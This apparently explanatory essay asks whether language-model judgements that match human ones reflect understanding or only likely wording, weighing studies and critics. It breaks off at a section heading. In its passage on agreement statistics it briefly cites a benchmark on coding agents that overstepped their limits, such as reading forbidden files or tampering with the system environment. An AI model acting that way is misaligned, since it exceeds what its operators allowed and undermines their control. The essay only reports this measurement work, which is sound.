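# Does agreement between human and AI judgements show shared understanding or only plausible wording?

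## What agreement between people and language models means

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text, and usually train further to answer as an assistant. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. People use them to write drafts and translate, and increasingly to judge whether a news site is reliable, whether an act was wrong, what caused an accident or which product a customer would pick. Their answers often match people's, but philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about what this agreement shows.

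News reliability is a good place to see the problem. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, gave six models the homepage text of 2,286 English-language news sites and asked for a label, "reliable" or "unreliable", without defining either word. NewsGuard, a company whose staff rate news sites by written rules on editorial standards, transparency and accuracy, had already rated every site. Of the 1,098 sites that NewsGuard rated unreliable, the models put between 85 and 97% in the same class. They did less well on the reliable ones, where GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick wrongly rejected about a third. (The other four were DeepSeek V3, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2. All six date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer models have long since overtaken them.)

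None of the models was shown NewsGuard's rulebook, so their agreement with its ratings needs explaining. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue that such agreement is only in the wording. In their view, a model has learned how language behaves but nothing about what is true. They say the text of a dubious homepage resembles text that people elsewhere call misinformation, which makes "unreliable" a likely continuation, so the model can produce the word without evaluating the site.

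The rival explanation is that a network trained on enough human writing acquires something like our concepts, standards and picture of the world, and that its judgements match ours because they are produced in partly the same way. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) defend the kind of inference behind this view. According to Erika Johnson's summary for the University of California, they weigh increasingly demanding kinds of evidence, as we do with other people, rather than look for a single decisive test, and they conclude that the best models already meet the standard of an expert. Their subject is general intelligence, but the same reasoning applies to rating news sites. We credit a colleague with understanding what makes a source reliable because of what she gets right, without needing to examine her brain.

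### How a model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given all the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In an example from Trott (2024), *Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds*, "water" gets a high probability after "I need a glass of", and most other words get almost none. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. When a setting called temperature is zero, the software picks the most probable token. At higher temperatures, it picks less probable tokens more often. Loru and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so each site got the label to which the model gave the highest probability.

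Researchers can also read the probabilities a model gives to each answer, instead of the answer it picks. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, put statements to 35 models and recorded how much probability each gave to "yes" and to "no", so each verdict was described by a pair of numbers.

The probabilities come from training. The network starts with arbitrary internal values and makes a prediction at each point in a huge body of human text. An automatic procedure compares each prediction with the token that came next and adjusts the values to make that token slightly more probable. For GPT-3, released in 2020, the text already ran to hundreds of billions of tokens. Nobody labels the sentences true or false during training. This is central to the argument of Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who say that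 true and false continuations are draws from the same distribution. Their opponents can accept this description, because the training target defines success without specifying what the network has to compute internally to achieve it.

In post-training, developers then show the model good answers, have people rate its answers, or reward it when an automatic check finds the result correct, and adjust the network accordingly. This can raise or lower the model's agreement with people. *Large Language Models for Psycholinguistic Plausibility Pretesting* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2024) compares models' and people's ratings of how plausible sentences such as "The cleaner ate the book" are. At the 13-billion-parameter size, Vicuna, a version of Meta's LLaMA trained further on ChatGPT conversations, tracked the human ratings better than LLaMA did on all four sets of sentences. Alpaca,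 a version of the same LLaMA tuned on instructions from another model, mostly tracked them worse. A current assistant's judgement therefore reflects particular raters and developers as well as the wider written record. Current models also tend to write out their reasoning before they answer, and many search the web first. They still produce the reasoning and the answer token by token, but the answer then depends on text that was not in the question.

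### Verdicts, criteria and what applies them

Two judges can reach the same verdict using different criteria, the things they count for or against what they are judging. For example, two readers might both call a site unreliable, one because it never corrects its errors and the other because its layout looks amateurish.

Now suppose both readers judge a news site by its corrections. One checks whether the site has fixed stories that turned out to be false. The other looks for a "Corrections" link at the foot of the page, having noticed that respectable sites carry one. If asked, both would name the same criterion, but they would disagree about a site whose corrections page is empty. They differ in the internal organisation that applies the criterion: what each takes a correction to be, what each thinks it is evidence of, and how that belief connects with others about reporters, owners and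 mistakes.

Hardly anyone denies that models and people often reach the same judgements. Loru and colleagues accept this, but add that the similarity is in the results, not the process. The dispute is over the criteria and internal organisation behind the judgements, and matching labels are only indirect evidence about those. The strength of that evidence depends partly on how good the match really is, which is less obvious than a figure like 97% suggests.

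### Measuring the match

Percentage agreement, the share of items on which two judges give the same label, is simple to understand but easy to inflate. A program that labelled every site "unreliable" would match NewsGuard on all 1,098 unreliable sites, which none of the six models did, and on 48% of the full set.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

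Chance agreement depends on how often each judge uses each label. To calculate it, as *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* sets out, one multiplies the two judges' proportions for each label and adds up the products. Suppose two raters each call 80% of sites unreliable. If they assigned labels at random in those proportions, both would say "unreliable" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of sites and "reliable" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would agree on 68% by chance. If they actually agree on 84%, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, which is halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The program that labels every site "unreliable" gets a kappa of exactly 0.

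Published agreement figures for models vary considerably. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews studies in which models graded medical text alongside experts. It reports a median raw agreement of 83% across 13 studies and a median kappa of 0.78 across ten.

Kappa can be near zero even when raters agree on almost every item, if one label is rare. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), models judged whether coding agents (programs that write and run software on their own) had overstepped their limits. Gemini 3 Flash reached a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on violations in reading files, but −0.01 on tampering with the system environment, which almost never happened. Suppose two raters each flag two items in a hundred, but never the same two. They agree on 96 items, but the agreement expected by chance is 96.08%, so kappa is −0.02. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* attributes such scores to a known paradox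 of the statistic, which is only part of the explanation. The low kappa in this example also reflects the raters' failure to agree on any item that either of them flagged, which the percentage alone would hide.

For ratings on a scale, researchers usually report a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of ratings rise and fall together. A constant gap doesn't affect it. If one judge marks every answer two points below another, their scores correlate perfectly even though they never match. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) therefore uses correlation only as a first step, then measures agreement with kappa. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* found gaps between models and human raters on answers about global health. GPT-5's odds of giving a higher score were about a third of the human raters', while Gemini 2.5 Pro's were nearly six times theirs.

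A correlation can also come from coarse distinctions. In one of Amouyal and colleagues' sets, which had 50 ordinary sentences such as "The nurse fetched the patient", GPT-3.5's average ratings correlated with people's at 0.79. The correlation fell to 0.31 for the difference in plausibility between the two sentences in each pair. None of these statistics measures whether two judges make errors on the same items, which is called error consistency.

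### How far people agree with one another

A model's agreement with people is hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with one another. In *DeepSurvey* (2026), a model and several human experts graded automatically written literature surveys. The model's kappa with the experts averaged 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement, but the experts' kappa with one another averaged only 0.70. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) describes it as standard practice to count a model as a reliable judge when it agrees with people about as well as they agree with one another.

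On some questions, people don't agree with each other very well. Nguyen and colleagues asked 2,046 people about 4,407 everyday statements, whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most others would. Of the 21 who rated "Eighty percent of success is showing up", 12 agreed with it. The researchers used the two answers to score how commonsensical a group finds each statement. When they split their human sample into random halves, the scores of the two halves correlated at 0.60. The best models' scores correlated with the human scores at 0.43, and GPT-4o's at 0.13.

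The relevant gap is therefore between 0.43 and 0.60, though 0.60 is probably too low a benchmark. Each half of the sample averaged only about a dozen ratings per statement, but the researchers compared the models with the full sample, which is less noisy. The usual correction for sample size suggests that two samples as large as the full one would correlate at about 0.75.

The ceiling set by agreement among people varies with the task. On sentence plausibility, ratings from halves of the human samples in Amouyal and colleagues' data correlated at between 0.87 and 0.94. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.78 to 0.92 when its prompt included rated examples of similar sentences. A correlation of 0.60 would therefore be a failure on plausibility, although on common sense it would be about as good as the correlation half the human sample achieves.

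### Matching an average and matching a person

Most of these comparisons are between a model's answers and the average of many people's. Averaging cancels individual quirks, so a model can come closer to the average than most of the people in it. Trott measured this effect for GPT-4 on ratings of English words. GPT-4's ratings of how concrete a word is correlated with the published averages at 0.80, against 0.67 for the typical participant, and it did better than about 70% of participants. Trott also found that it took the mean of two people's ratings to beat GPT-4 on how closely two uses of a word are related, three people's on concreteness and eleven people's on how pleasant a word is. The correlation of 0.95 that Dillion and colleagues found between a model's moral ratings and people's was also with averages.

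A group's average rating may not reflect the view of anyone in it. If half the group rates an act 1 and the other half rates it 7, the mean is 4. A model that answers 4 matches the mean exactly but is three points away from every person's rating.

Models' answers also vary far less than people's do. Amouyal and colleagues drew 20 ratings per sentence from each model at a high temperature, and these still varied much less than human ratings. They suggest that each model rating acts like a mean of N human ratings, whose variance is the human variance divided by N. If so, a human standard deviation three times the model's would mean that N is nine. Nguyen and colleagues explain the near-certain answers they saw in many models differently, suggesting that post-training pushes a model towards single, highly rewarded answers. Another possible reason for the low variation is that 20 ratings from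 one model are more like one person answering the same question 20 times than like 20 people answering it.

The alternative is to treat the model as one more respondent. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, the best model, Mixtral-8x22B, sided with the majority and predicted it better than 64.5% of people did, while 25 of the 35 models fell below the human median. *Judge's Verdict* computes a model's kappa with each human rater separately and checks whether the result is within one standard deviation of the human raters' kappa with each other, so a model can fail by agreeing with people too much.

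Agreement also depends on which people a model is compared with. *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?* reviews research in which models' moral ratings matched those of English-speaking participants better than those of people around the world. Experts may also differ from everyone else. Loru and colleagues had 50 Italian adults with no special training rate news sites by a set procedure, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash follow the same steps. On the 27 sites that both the participants and Gemini could rate, the participants' ratings had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's expert ratings, and Gemini rated 77% of the sites that participants had found reliable as unreliable.

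## The view that models match human judgement only in wording

Quattrociocchi and colleagues expect the match between models and people to get closer, so a closer match would not change their minds. They think more data and larger networks make a model better at predicting text without giving it any access to what the text is about. They therefore expect its answers to sound increasingly like a person's judgement, while the process that produces them stays as different from judgement as it is now.

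Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues put forward a well-known precursor of this view in 2021, when they called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that the models string words together according to how words usually combine, with no reference to meaning. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) note that the phrase has since become a popular way of thinking about AI, and that people apply it to models quite unlike the ones Bender and her co-authors discussed. Quattrociocchi and colleagues build on the 2021 paper by adding an account of how people make judgements, which lets them specify what models lack.

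### Seven stages and seven fault lines

They divide human judgement into seven stages and pair each with the step that replaces it in a language model. At every stage they identify a "fault line", where the two processes differ in kind even if the verdicts agree.

| Fault line | What a person does | What a model does in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Takes in sights, sounds, tone of voice and social cues | Receives text |
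| Parsing | Picks out objects, people and intentions | Splits the text into tokens |
| Experience | Draws on memories, learned concepts and an intuitive sense of physics and of other minds | Matches patterns in embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for tokens |
| Motivation | Attends to what matters, given emotions and goals | Passes numbers through the layers of the network |
| Causality | Reasons about causes and about what would have happened otherwise | Combines the parts of the text it has received |
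| Metacognition | Notices doubt, looks for errors and sometimes withholds judgement | Always produces an output, usually a confident one |
| Value | Commits to a verdict that reflects personal values and has consequences | Predicts the next token |

In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, Quattrociocchi asks readers to imagine a doctor who has read millions of patient reports but has never encountered a body. The diagnoses would sound right, but patients would lose confidence in them on learning where they came from. The example illustrates a difference common to all seven contrasts. People get feedback on their judgements from contradicting evidence, other people's objections and the consequences of their mistakes. A model faces no consequences for contradicting itself, and it can respond to a challenge only by producing more text.

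Some of the fault lines rest on facts that hardly anyone disputes, such as that a chatbot has no childhood and nothing at stake, though people do dispute whether rating a news site requires either. Others imply something measurable. On metacognition, for example, Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that models cannot track the reliability of their own representations, and that a model's "I'm not sure" does not reflect any internal signal of confidence.

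Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had already measured a signal of this sort. For multiple-choice exam questions, they recorded the probability that GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 gave to the option they chose. For trivia questions, they asked GPT-4o mini whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true". They then calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer had a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50% by chance. The figure was 75% for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and 78% for GPT-4o mini. Even these models, which are now old, carried information about which of their answers were likely to be wrong. It is fair to object that carrying this information is different from monitoring oneself and acting on it, but that objection is weaker than the claim that models cannot track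 their own reliability at all.

### A person with institutions and a model without

Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, accept the warning about fluent answers but think it rests on the wrong comparison. The comparison is between an adult with a body, an education, colleagues and institutions and a bare network, without the instructions, search tools and databases that developers build around it or the people who check what it writes. They argue that much of the gap between the two comes from the choice of what to compare.

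At the parsing stage, for example, the table compares the model's first step with the finished result of the human process. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that splitting text into tokens can lead to errors no human would make, as when "therapist" breaks into "the" and "rapist". But later layers of the model recombine the pieces, and human vision also starts with patches of light and dark. Cabitza and Colombo go further and doubt that the stages correspond at all. They compare tokenisation to the movement of a pen, which is necessary for writing a legal argument but is not a poor version of interpreting it.

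They also think the human column describes people's judgement too favourably. People often mistake correlation for cause, express more confidence than they should and fail to suspend judgement when the evidence is thin. When human knowledge is reliable, it is often because written records, replication and review by others catch such mistakes. For example, the untrained participants who rated news in Loru and colleagues' experiment did not match NewsGuard's staff, who work from written rules.

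It would be fairer to compare an individual with a model on its own, or an institution with a model in the system where people use it. Cabitza and Colombo illustrate the difference with two clinicians who use the same model. One asks it questions directly. The other uses it through software that retrieves passages from an accredited guideline, shows where sources conflict and requires the clinician to sign off each claim before it enters the patient's record. The second clinician has much better grounds for relying on the model's output. Quattrociocchi and colleagues discuss retrieval and other tools, but they call these partial mitigations and warn that such tools may make matters worse by making the answers more persuasive.

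The objection reduces the contrast between people and models but does not remove it, because a person alone on an island still has perception, memories and something at stake. It also gives no reason to credit the model with beliefs. Cabitza and Colombo also deny that the model has beliefs, and they locate knowledge in the whole practice of producing, checking and using text.

### Text generation as a walk on a graph

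The fault lines rest on a more general argument about what a language model is. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a model's output as a walk on a graph. Each point is a token, with an arrow to every token that might follow it and a probability on each arrow. The model generates text by moving from point to point, choosing arrows at random according to their probabilities. On their account, nothing in the walk steers it towards the truth. It tends to stay where the probabilities are high, among common phrases and standard ways of framing a subject, and observers mistake this for a settled opinion. Because the walk reaches true and false statements in the same way, they regard hallucinations (invented facts) as the system's normal operation, and true statements as cases where the likely wording happens to fit the facts.

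Taken literally, this describes a much older and weaker kind of program. If the arrows leaving "of" had fixed probabilities, "I need a glass of" and "She was elected president of" would have the same continuations. Such a program needs one number for each pair of tokens, or 2.5 billion numbers for a vocabulary of 50,000, and it writes gibberish. In a language model, the probabilities depend on all the text so far. Quattrociocchi and colleagues allow for this by writing the probability of the next token as P(· | c), where c is the entire sequence up to that point. The walker's position is therefore the whole context, not just the last token.

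This makes the graph enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the number of possible contexts only ten tokens long is

50,000¹⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷

No computer could store a table with a row for each of the 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token sequences, and no body of text could supply the entries. A hundred trillion tokens of training text contain at most 10¹⁴ such sequences, or one in 10³³ of the possible ones. Most of the possible sequences are nonsense, but the sensible ones still far outnumber those ever written down, and real prompts are often thousands of tokens long. A model can therefore hardly ever look up what followed the same context in its training data. It has to compute the probabilities, using a network far smaller than the table would be.

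The dispute is about how the network arrives at its probabilities, which the graph doesn't show. One network might get them from associations between words and another by working out what situation the text describes. If their probabilities were the same, their graphs would be identical. One could also draw such a graph for a person writing an email. Some words are more likely than others to follow what she has typed so far, and none of the arrows is labelled "true", but this gives us no reason to think that she has no beliefs. Quattrociocchi and colleagues' claim that there is "no internal symmetry break" between true and false continuations is about the inside of the network, so it needs evidence beyond the graph. Cabitza and Colombo likewise call the metaphor "insufficiently discriminating".

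If models are confined to familiar wording, as the argument holds, they should fail when the right answer requires wording that hardly ever occurs. Zimmerman and colleagues tested this by describing invented languages to models in plain English. The rules combined rare features with ones found in no known language, and the prompts contained no examples to copy, so familiar patterns often pointed to the wrong output. The researchers collected 50 outputs per rule from each of GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama model without post-training, and Qwen both with and without written-out reasoning. For each rule, at least one model clearly followed it, and for most rules, most of the models did. Some translations matched the answer key exactly.

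The models also made plenty of mistakes, and familiar wording still strongly influenced what they wrote. Zimmerman and colleagues claim only to have shown that models can sometimes follow the meaning of an instruction even when the statistics of its wording favour a different response. That is enough to rule out the strong form of the parrot view, that surface patterns explain everything a model does.

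### The probability of a sentence and the plausibility of an event

The phrase "linguistic plausibility" invites a confusion between how expected a sentence is and how likely the event it describes is. A model's probability for a sentence comes from multiplying together the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. Researchers usually work with logarithms, which turns the product into a sum:

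log P(sentence) = Σ log P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

Every extra token lowers a sentence's total probability, and a rare word lowers it a lot. "The instructor purchased the computer" describes much the same event as "The teacher bought the laptop", but its probability may be quite different. People also tend to write about what is unusual, so how often an event is mentioned does not match how often it happens.

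Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2023), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, measured how closely the probability a model gives a sentence matches the plausibility of the event it describes. They tested five models, from BERT (2018) to MPT (2023), on pairs of sentences with the same words in a different order. When only one event was possible, unlike "The laptop bought the teacher", the models gave it the higher probability in 93 to 98% of pairs, and people rated it more plausible in every pair. When both events were possible but one was unlikely ("The boy tutored the nanny"), the models favoured the likelier event in 74 to 84% of pairs, compared with 95% for people. The models' scores reflected both the plausibility of the event and surface features of the sentence. The scores stayed similar when a sentence was put in the passive, but less so when its words were replaced by synonyms.

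In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) tested word association against what is physically possible. They gave 35 models without post-training, including versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, pairs such as "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer" and "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake". The first sentence is odd but possible, while the second is impossible but uses a word closely related to cars. On pairs like these, every model preferred the impossible sentence at least half the time, and larger models often did worse than smaller ones. This comes close to demonstrating what Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe, since word association overrode the elementary fact that a brake can't give anyone a parking ticket.

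But sentence probability is only the model's output. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked at the network's internal activity instead. They took pairs of sentences, one describing a probable event and the other an impossible one, and recorded the activity at each full stop. They then subtracted the activity for the impossible sentence from the activity for the probable one. Averaging these differences over many pairs gave a direction in the network's internal space from impossible to probable. They built similar directions for other pairs of categories and measured where new sentences fell along each one. In models with at least 2 billion parameters (the adjustable values inside a network), these positions separated the categories at least as well as sentence probability did, and sometimes far better. They also did so on trap sentences from the same source as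 the parking-ticket ones.

They then used these positions to predict what share of people would call an event possible. For Gemma-2-9B, the results included:

| Someone is about to … | People who said "possible" | Predicted from internal activity | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
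| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The model evidently contained information about what can happen that its sentence probabilities mostly did not reflect. It is less certain whether the model uses that information. Lepori and colleagues changed what models wrote by shifting the models' activity along these directions, but they call this evidence preliminary.

Two sentences can also differ in probability when the events they describe are about equally likely. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, asked people about impossible events, such as baking a cake inside a freezer, and inconceivable ones, such as baking a cake inside a sigh. People could tell the two kinds apart, yet rated both as having almost no chance of happening. A model can still assign a much lower probability to "sigh" than to "freezer" after the words "baking a cake inside a".

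*Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (2026), a study of Turkish, also supports the wording view. It used sentences in which a clause could describe either of two nouns, as in "the servant of the actress who was on the balcony". When the event made one reading more plausible, Turkish speakers chose that reading 38.9 percentage points more often. In three language models the effect was much weaker and less consistent, and in one it was reversed. However, the comparison relied on the probabilities the models assigned to continuations, the same kind of measure that performed badly on the example of cleaning clouds.

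None of these experiments asked a model for a judgement. When Amouyal and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate sentences for plausibility, with some rated examples in the prompt, its ratings followed people's closely. The parking-ticket result therefore shows that whether an event is possible has a weak influence on the probabilities a model gives to words, not that the model would answer yes if asked whether a brake can write a ticket.

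### Epistemia

Quattrociocchi and colleagues use the word "epistemia" for the condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation. Someone asks a question, receives a finished answer and feels that they know, although neither they nor the model has weighed any evidence. The researchers state that this "does not depend on error rates" and persists even when the answers are accurate and the model's confidence matches how often it is right.

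Epistemia is a claim about how answers are produced, so it is reasonable that accuracy can't count against it, though other evidence might. A pupil who copies from a neighbour can get full marks without understanding anything, but a teacher can find this out by changing the numbers in the problem or asking the pupil which step might be wrong. Quattrociocchi and colleagues recommend similar tests of whether a model asks for missing information, whether its conclusions change when the causes change but the associations stay the same, whether it copes when a familiar correlation no longer holds, and whether it declines to answer when it should.

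The authors don't say that they would withdraw the diagnosis if a model passed all of these, and some of what they write suggests they wouldn't. They say that epistemia comes from the architecture of generative systems and remains even when a system is "behaviorally aligned". If the architecture settles the matter regardless of behaviour, then language models lack "evaluation" by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise.

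The fault lines are better read as separate hypotheses about particular models, some of which may be true and others false. Their own tests can then count for or against them. On this reading, the results from Steyvers and colleagues are evidence against part of the hypothesis about metacognition, and the parking ticket case is evidence for part of the one about experience.

### How people take fluency for reliability

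In Scientific American, Quattrociocchi describes epistemia differently, as a flaw in how people interpret models. This claim about readers is much easier to test.

People tend to believe what is easy to read. *Processing of veracity cues* describes an experiment in which Reber and Schwarz showed people true and false statements in different colours. Participants judged black-on-white statements to be true more often than chance, whether or not they were true, but judged yellow-on-white statements to be true at chance level. The experiment did not involve a language model. Ease of reading can mislead readers whether a person or a model wrote the text, so the effect does not show whether the writer evaluated the claim.

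Length has a similar effect. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people read a model's explanation of its answer and estimated the chance that the answer was right. Long explanations, of roughly 60 to 120 words, made people more confident than short ones but no better at telling right answers from wrong. With the models' ordinary explanations, people's estimates were higher for a right answer than for a wrong one only about 59 or 60% of the time, compared with 75 to 78% for the models' own probabilities.

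*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* found that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they came with citations, even random ones. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, but they may have checked because they already had doubts.

It is less clear whether explanations mislead people on balance. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates hard science and maths problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong. One group saw only the answers. Others also saw the model's reasoning, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments on both sides. The researchers conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is correct. However, their figures show that one-sided arguments increased acceptance of right answers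 more than wrong ones. People who saw only the answers accepted 61% of the right ones and 53% of the wrong ones, while those who also saw a one-sided argument accepted 75% and 58%. People who saw arguments on both sides accepted 68% of the right answers and 47% of the wrong ones, so they accepted fewer errors than people who saw only the answers. Each group had only 25 people, however, and differences of a few points could easily be chance.

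Other experiments also find that readers respond to both presentation and content. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment with 308 people. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. In *Seeing the reasoning* (2026), a study of 68 people checking facts, trust rose with expressions of certainty and when the model's reasoning was correct. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues found that evaluators relied more on form and fluency as tasks grew denser over three rounds, and missed well-written errors, although the tasks and scoring methods also changed between rounds.

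Wording can also help people judge an answer. Steyvers and colleagues had models write explanations that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and people adjusted their confidence accordingly. When the researchers kept only cases where the phrase matched the model's internal probability, people were noticeably better at telling which answers were right.

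## The view that models share real structure with human thought

Chen and colleagues base their case for language models on inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best account for what we observe. If a student solves unfamiliar problems, explains her steps and notices a mistake in the question, understanding accounts for this better than luck or a good memory. Chen and colleagues think the same inference applies to models.

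Chen and colleagues define general intelligence as strong performance (depth) across many domains (breadth), such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. They don't require perfection, mastery of every field or a brain like ours. They sort the evidence into three tiers, which Johnson describes. The lowest, the Turing-test tier, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. (In a test reported in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time.) The expert tier requires gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues placed the best models of early 2026 in the first two tiers, and added that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

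In a comment under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that a large enough look-up table could reply correctly to every typed question without being at all intelligent. He grants that the table might have to be bigger than the visible universe, but thinks this is irrelevant to a conceptual point. He is right that behaviour can't define intelligence. But Chen and colleagues' argument also relies on an inference about existing machines, and size matters to that inference because a table too big to build can't be producing ChatGPT's answers.

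Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, rejects the inference altogether. He compares AI to the stage magicians Penn and Teller, whose methods can only simulate magic, however good the show is. He argues that computers can likewise only simulate intelligence, because they respond to the physical form of symbols and not to their meaning. One weakness of the comparison is that a program that solves an equation really has solved it, while a magician only appears to saw someone in half. Feser would answer that in humans, solving equations follows from intelligence, which is itself the capacity to form concepts and reason with them. That may be so, but he then needs some way to tell whether a system has concepts, and he relies on a claim about what computers can do that his opponents dispute.

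### Parrots, world models and bodies

Chen and colleagues argue that models can solve really new problems, which should be impossible if models only recombine patterns from their training data. According to Vannacci, in *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, their argument begins with models solving new mathematical problems.

Several readers in the discussion at Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) put the parrot objection in statistical terms, arguing that models can interpolate, or fill in gaps between examples they have seen, but can't extrapolate beyond those examples. Another reader answered that this distinction breaks down when data have many dimensions. Suppose a text has 1,000 independent features, each with a 99% chance of falling within the range seen in training. The chance that all of them do is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Nearly every new text would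 then count as extrapolation in some respect, so the objection needs a better account of what "new" means.

Chen and colleagues answer the objection that models have no world model by arguing that having one only takes the ability to say what would happen if circumstances were different. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Melanie Mitchell also expects a world model to be efficient to use and relevant to the agent's tasks. She gives the example of a photo of a complicated street scene. Our intuitive physics, biology and psychology let us see why the people and the dog are behaving as they are, guess what will happen next and plan what to do as a driver. Answering questions about how the scene might have been different is only one of several uses of this model. A system that had memorised the answers to a great many "what if" questions would do well by Chen and colleagues' standard but badly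 by Mitchell's.

They answer the objection about bodies with two examples: an alien who communicates by radio, and the physicist Stephen Hawking, who for years dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. The Hawking example is not very good, because he learned to walk and talk as a child, long before he lost the ability to move. His case shows that a person can remain intelligent with little movement, but not that anything can become intelligent without a body. The University of Western Australia's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* stresses early childhood, when infants learn through touch, movement, imitation and shared attention. The alien is a better example, although, as Maudlin points out, we would assume that it had evolved somewhat as we did.

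### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Nature also published a short reply to Chen and colleagues by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus. In the longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they accept that models do well on many tests but deny that this is enough. They argue that tests are easy to game. Eugene Goostman, an early chatbot, was said to have passed the Turing test by using conversational tricks on gullible judges, and developers now train models on material closely resembling the tests.

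Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus also argue that different processes can produce the same behaviour. In 1964, Herrnstein and Loveland trained pigeons to tell photographs with people from photographs without, and the birds then sorted new photographs correctly. The three say this success doesn't imply abstraction or flexible reasoning. That seems right, but we also know the pigeons' limits from their behaviour, since they can't do anything else with the concept of a person. The example is a reason to test models more widely rather than to distrust behaviour as evidence.

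The definition of intelligence they cite with most approval is itself about behaviour. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2007:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is an agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. The sum runs over all computable environments. This is a much harder test than a list of exams, but the formula doesn't include how the agent chooses its actions, so it can't support the claim that the right behaviour might come from the wrong process.

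The two sides therefore disagree partly about words. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence as competence across many fields at about the level of an individual person. A system can have it without acting on its own initiative, like the oracle at Delphi, which spoke only when consulted. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus define it as reliable competence in unfamiliar conditions, including the ability to pursue goals without people setting up the task and correcting the result. A model that passed every exam but did nothing until asked would meet only the first definition. Chen and colleagues also aren't entirely consistent. As Daniel Story noted at Daily Nous, they start from a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, then call it bias to include the tasks that involve movement. *Turing cycles* (2026) describes human-level intelligence as a "grab bag of abilities",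 which would mean that whether a model has it can depend on the sense intended.

Some of the disagreement is about facts that change quickly. In the Leiter Reports discussion, Franz-Peter Griesmaier pointed to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions on which models had scored between 2 and 14%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with access to tools.

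Higher scores would not settle whether models judge as we do, and Chen and colleagues don't say they would. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces their claim to functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by the role it plays rather than the material it is made of. A functionalist can hold that a network shares the organisation of human thought, but Chen and colleagues claim instead that an intelligent system need not copy human cognitive architecture. If they are right, a model could judge news sites expertly using criteria that no person has ever used. The view that models and people share more than competence therefore needs a further argument.

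### Why predicting text might require a picture of the world

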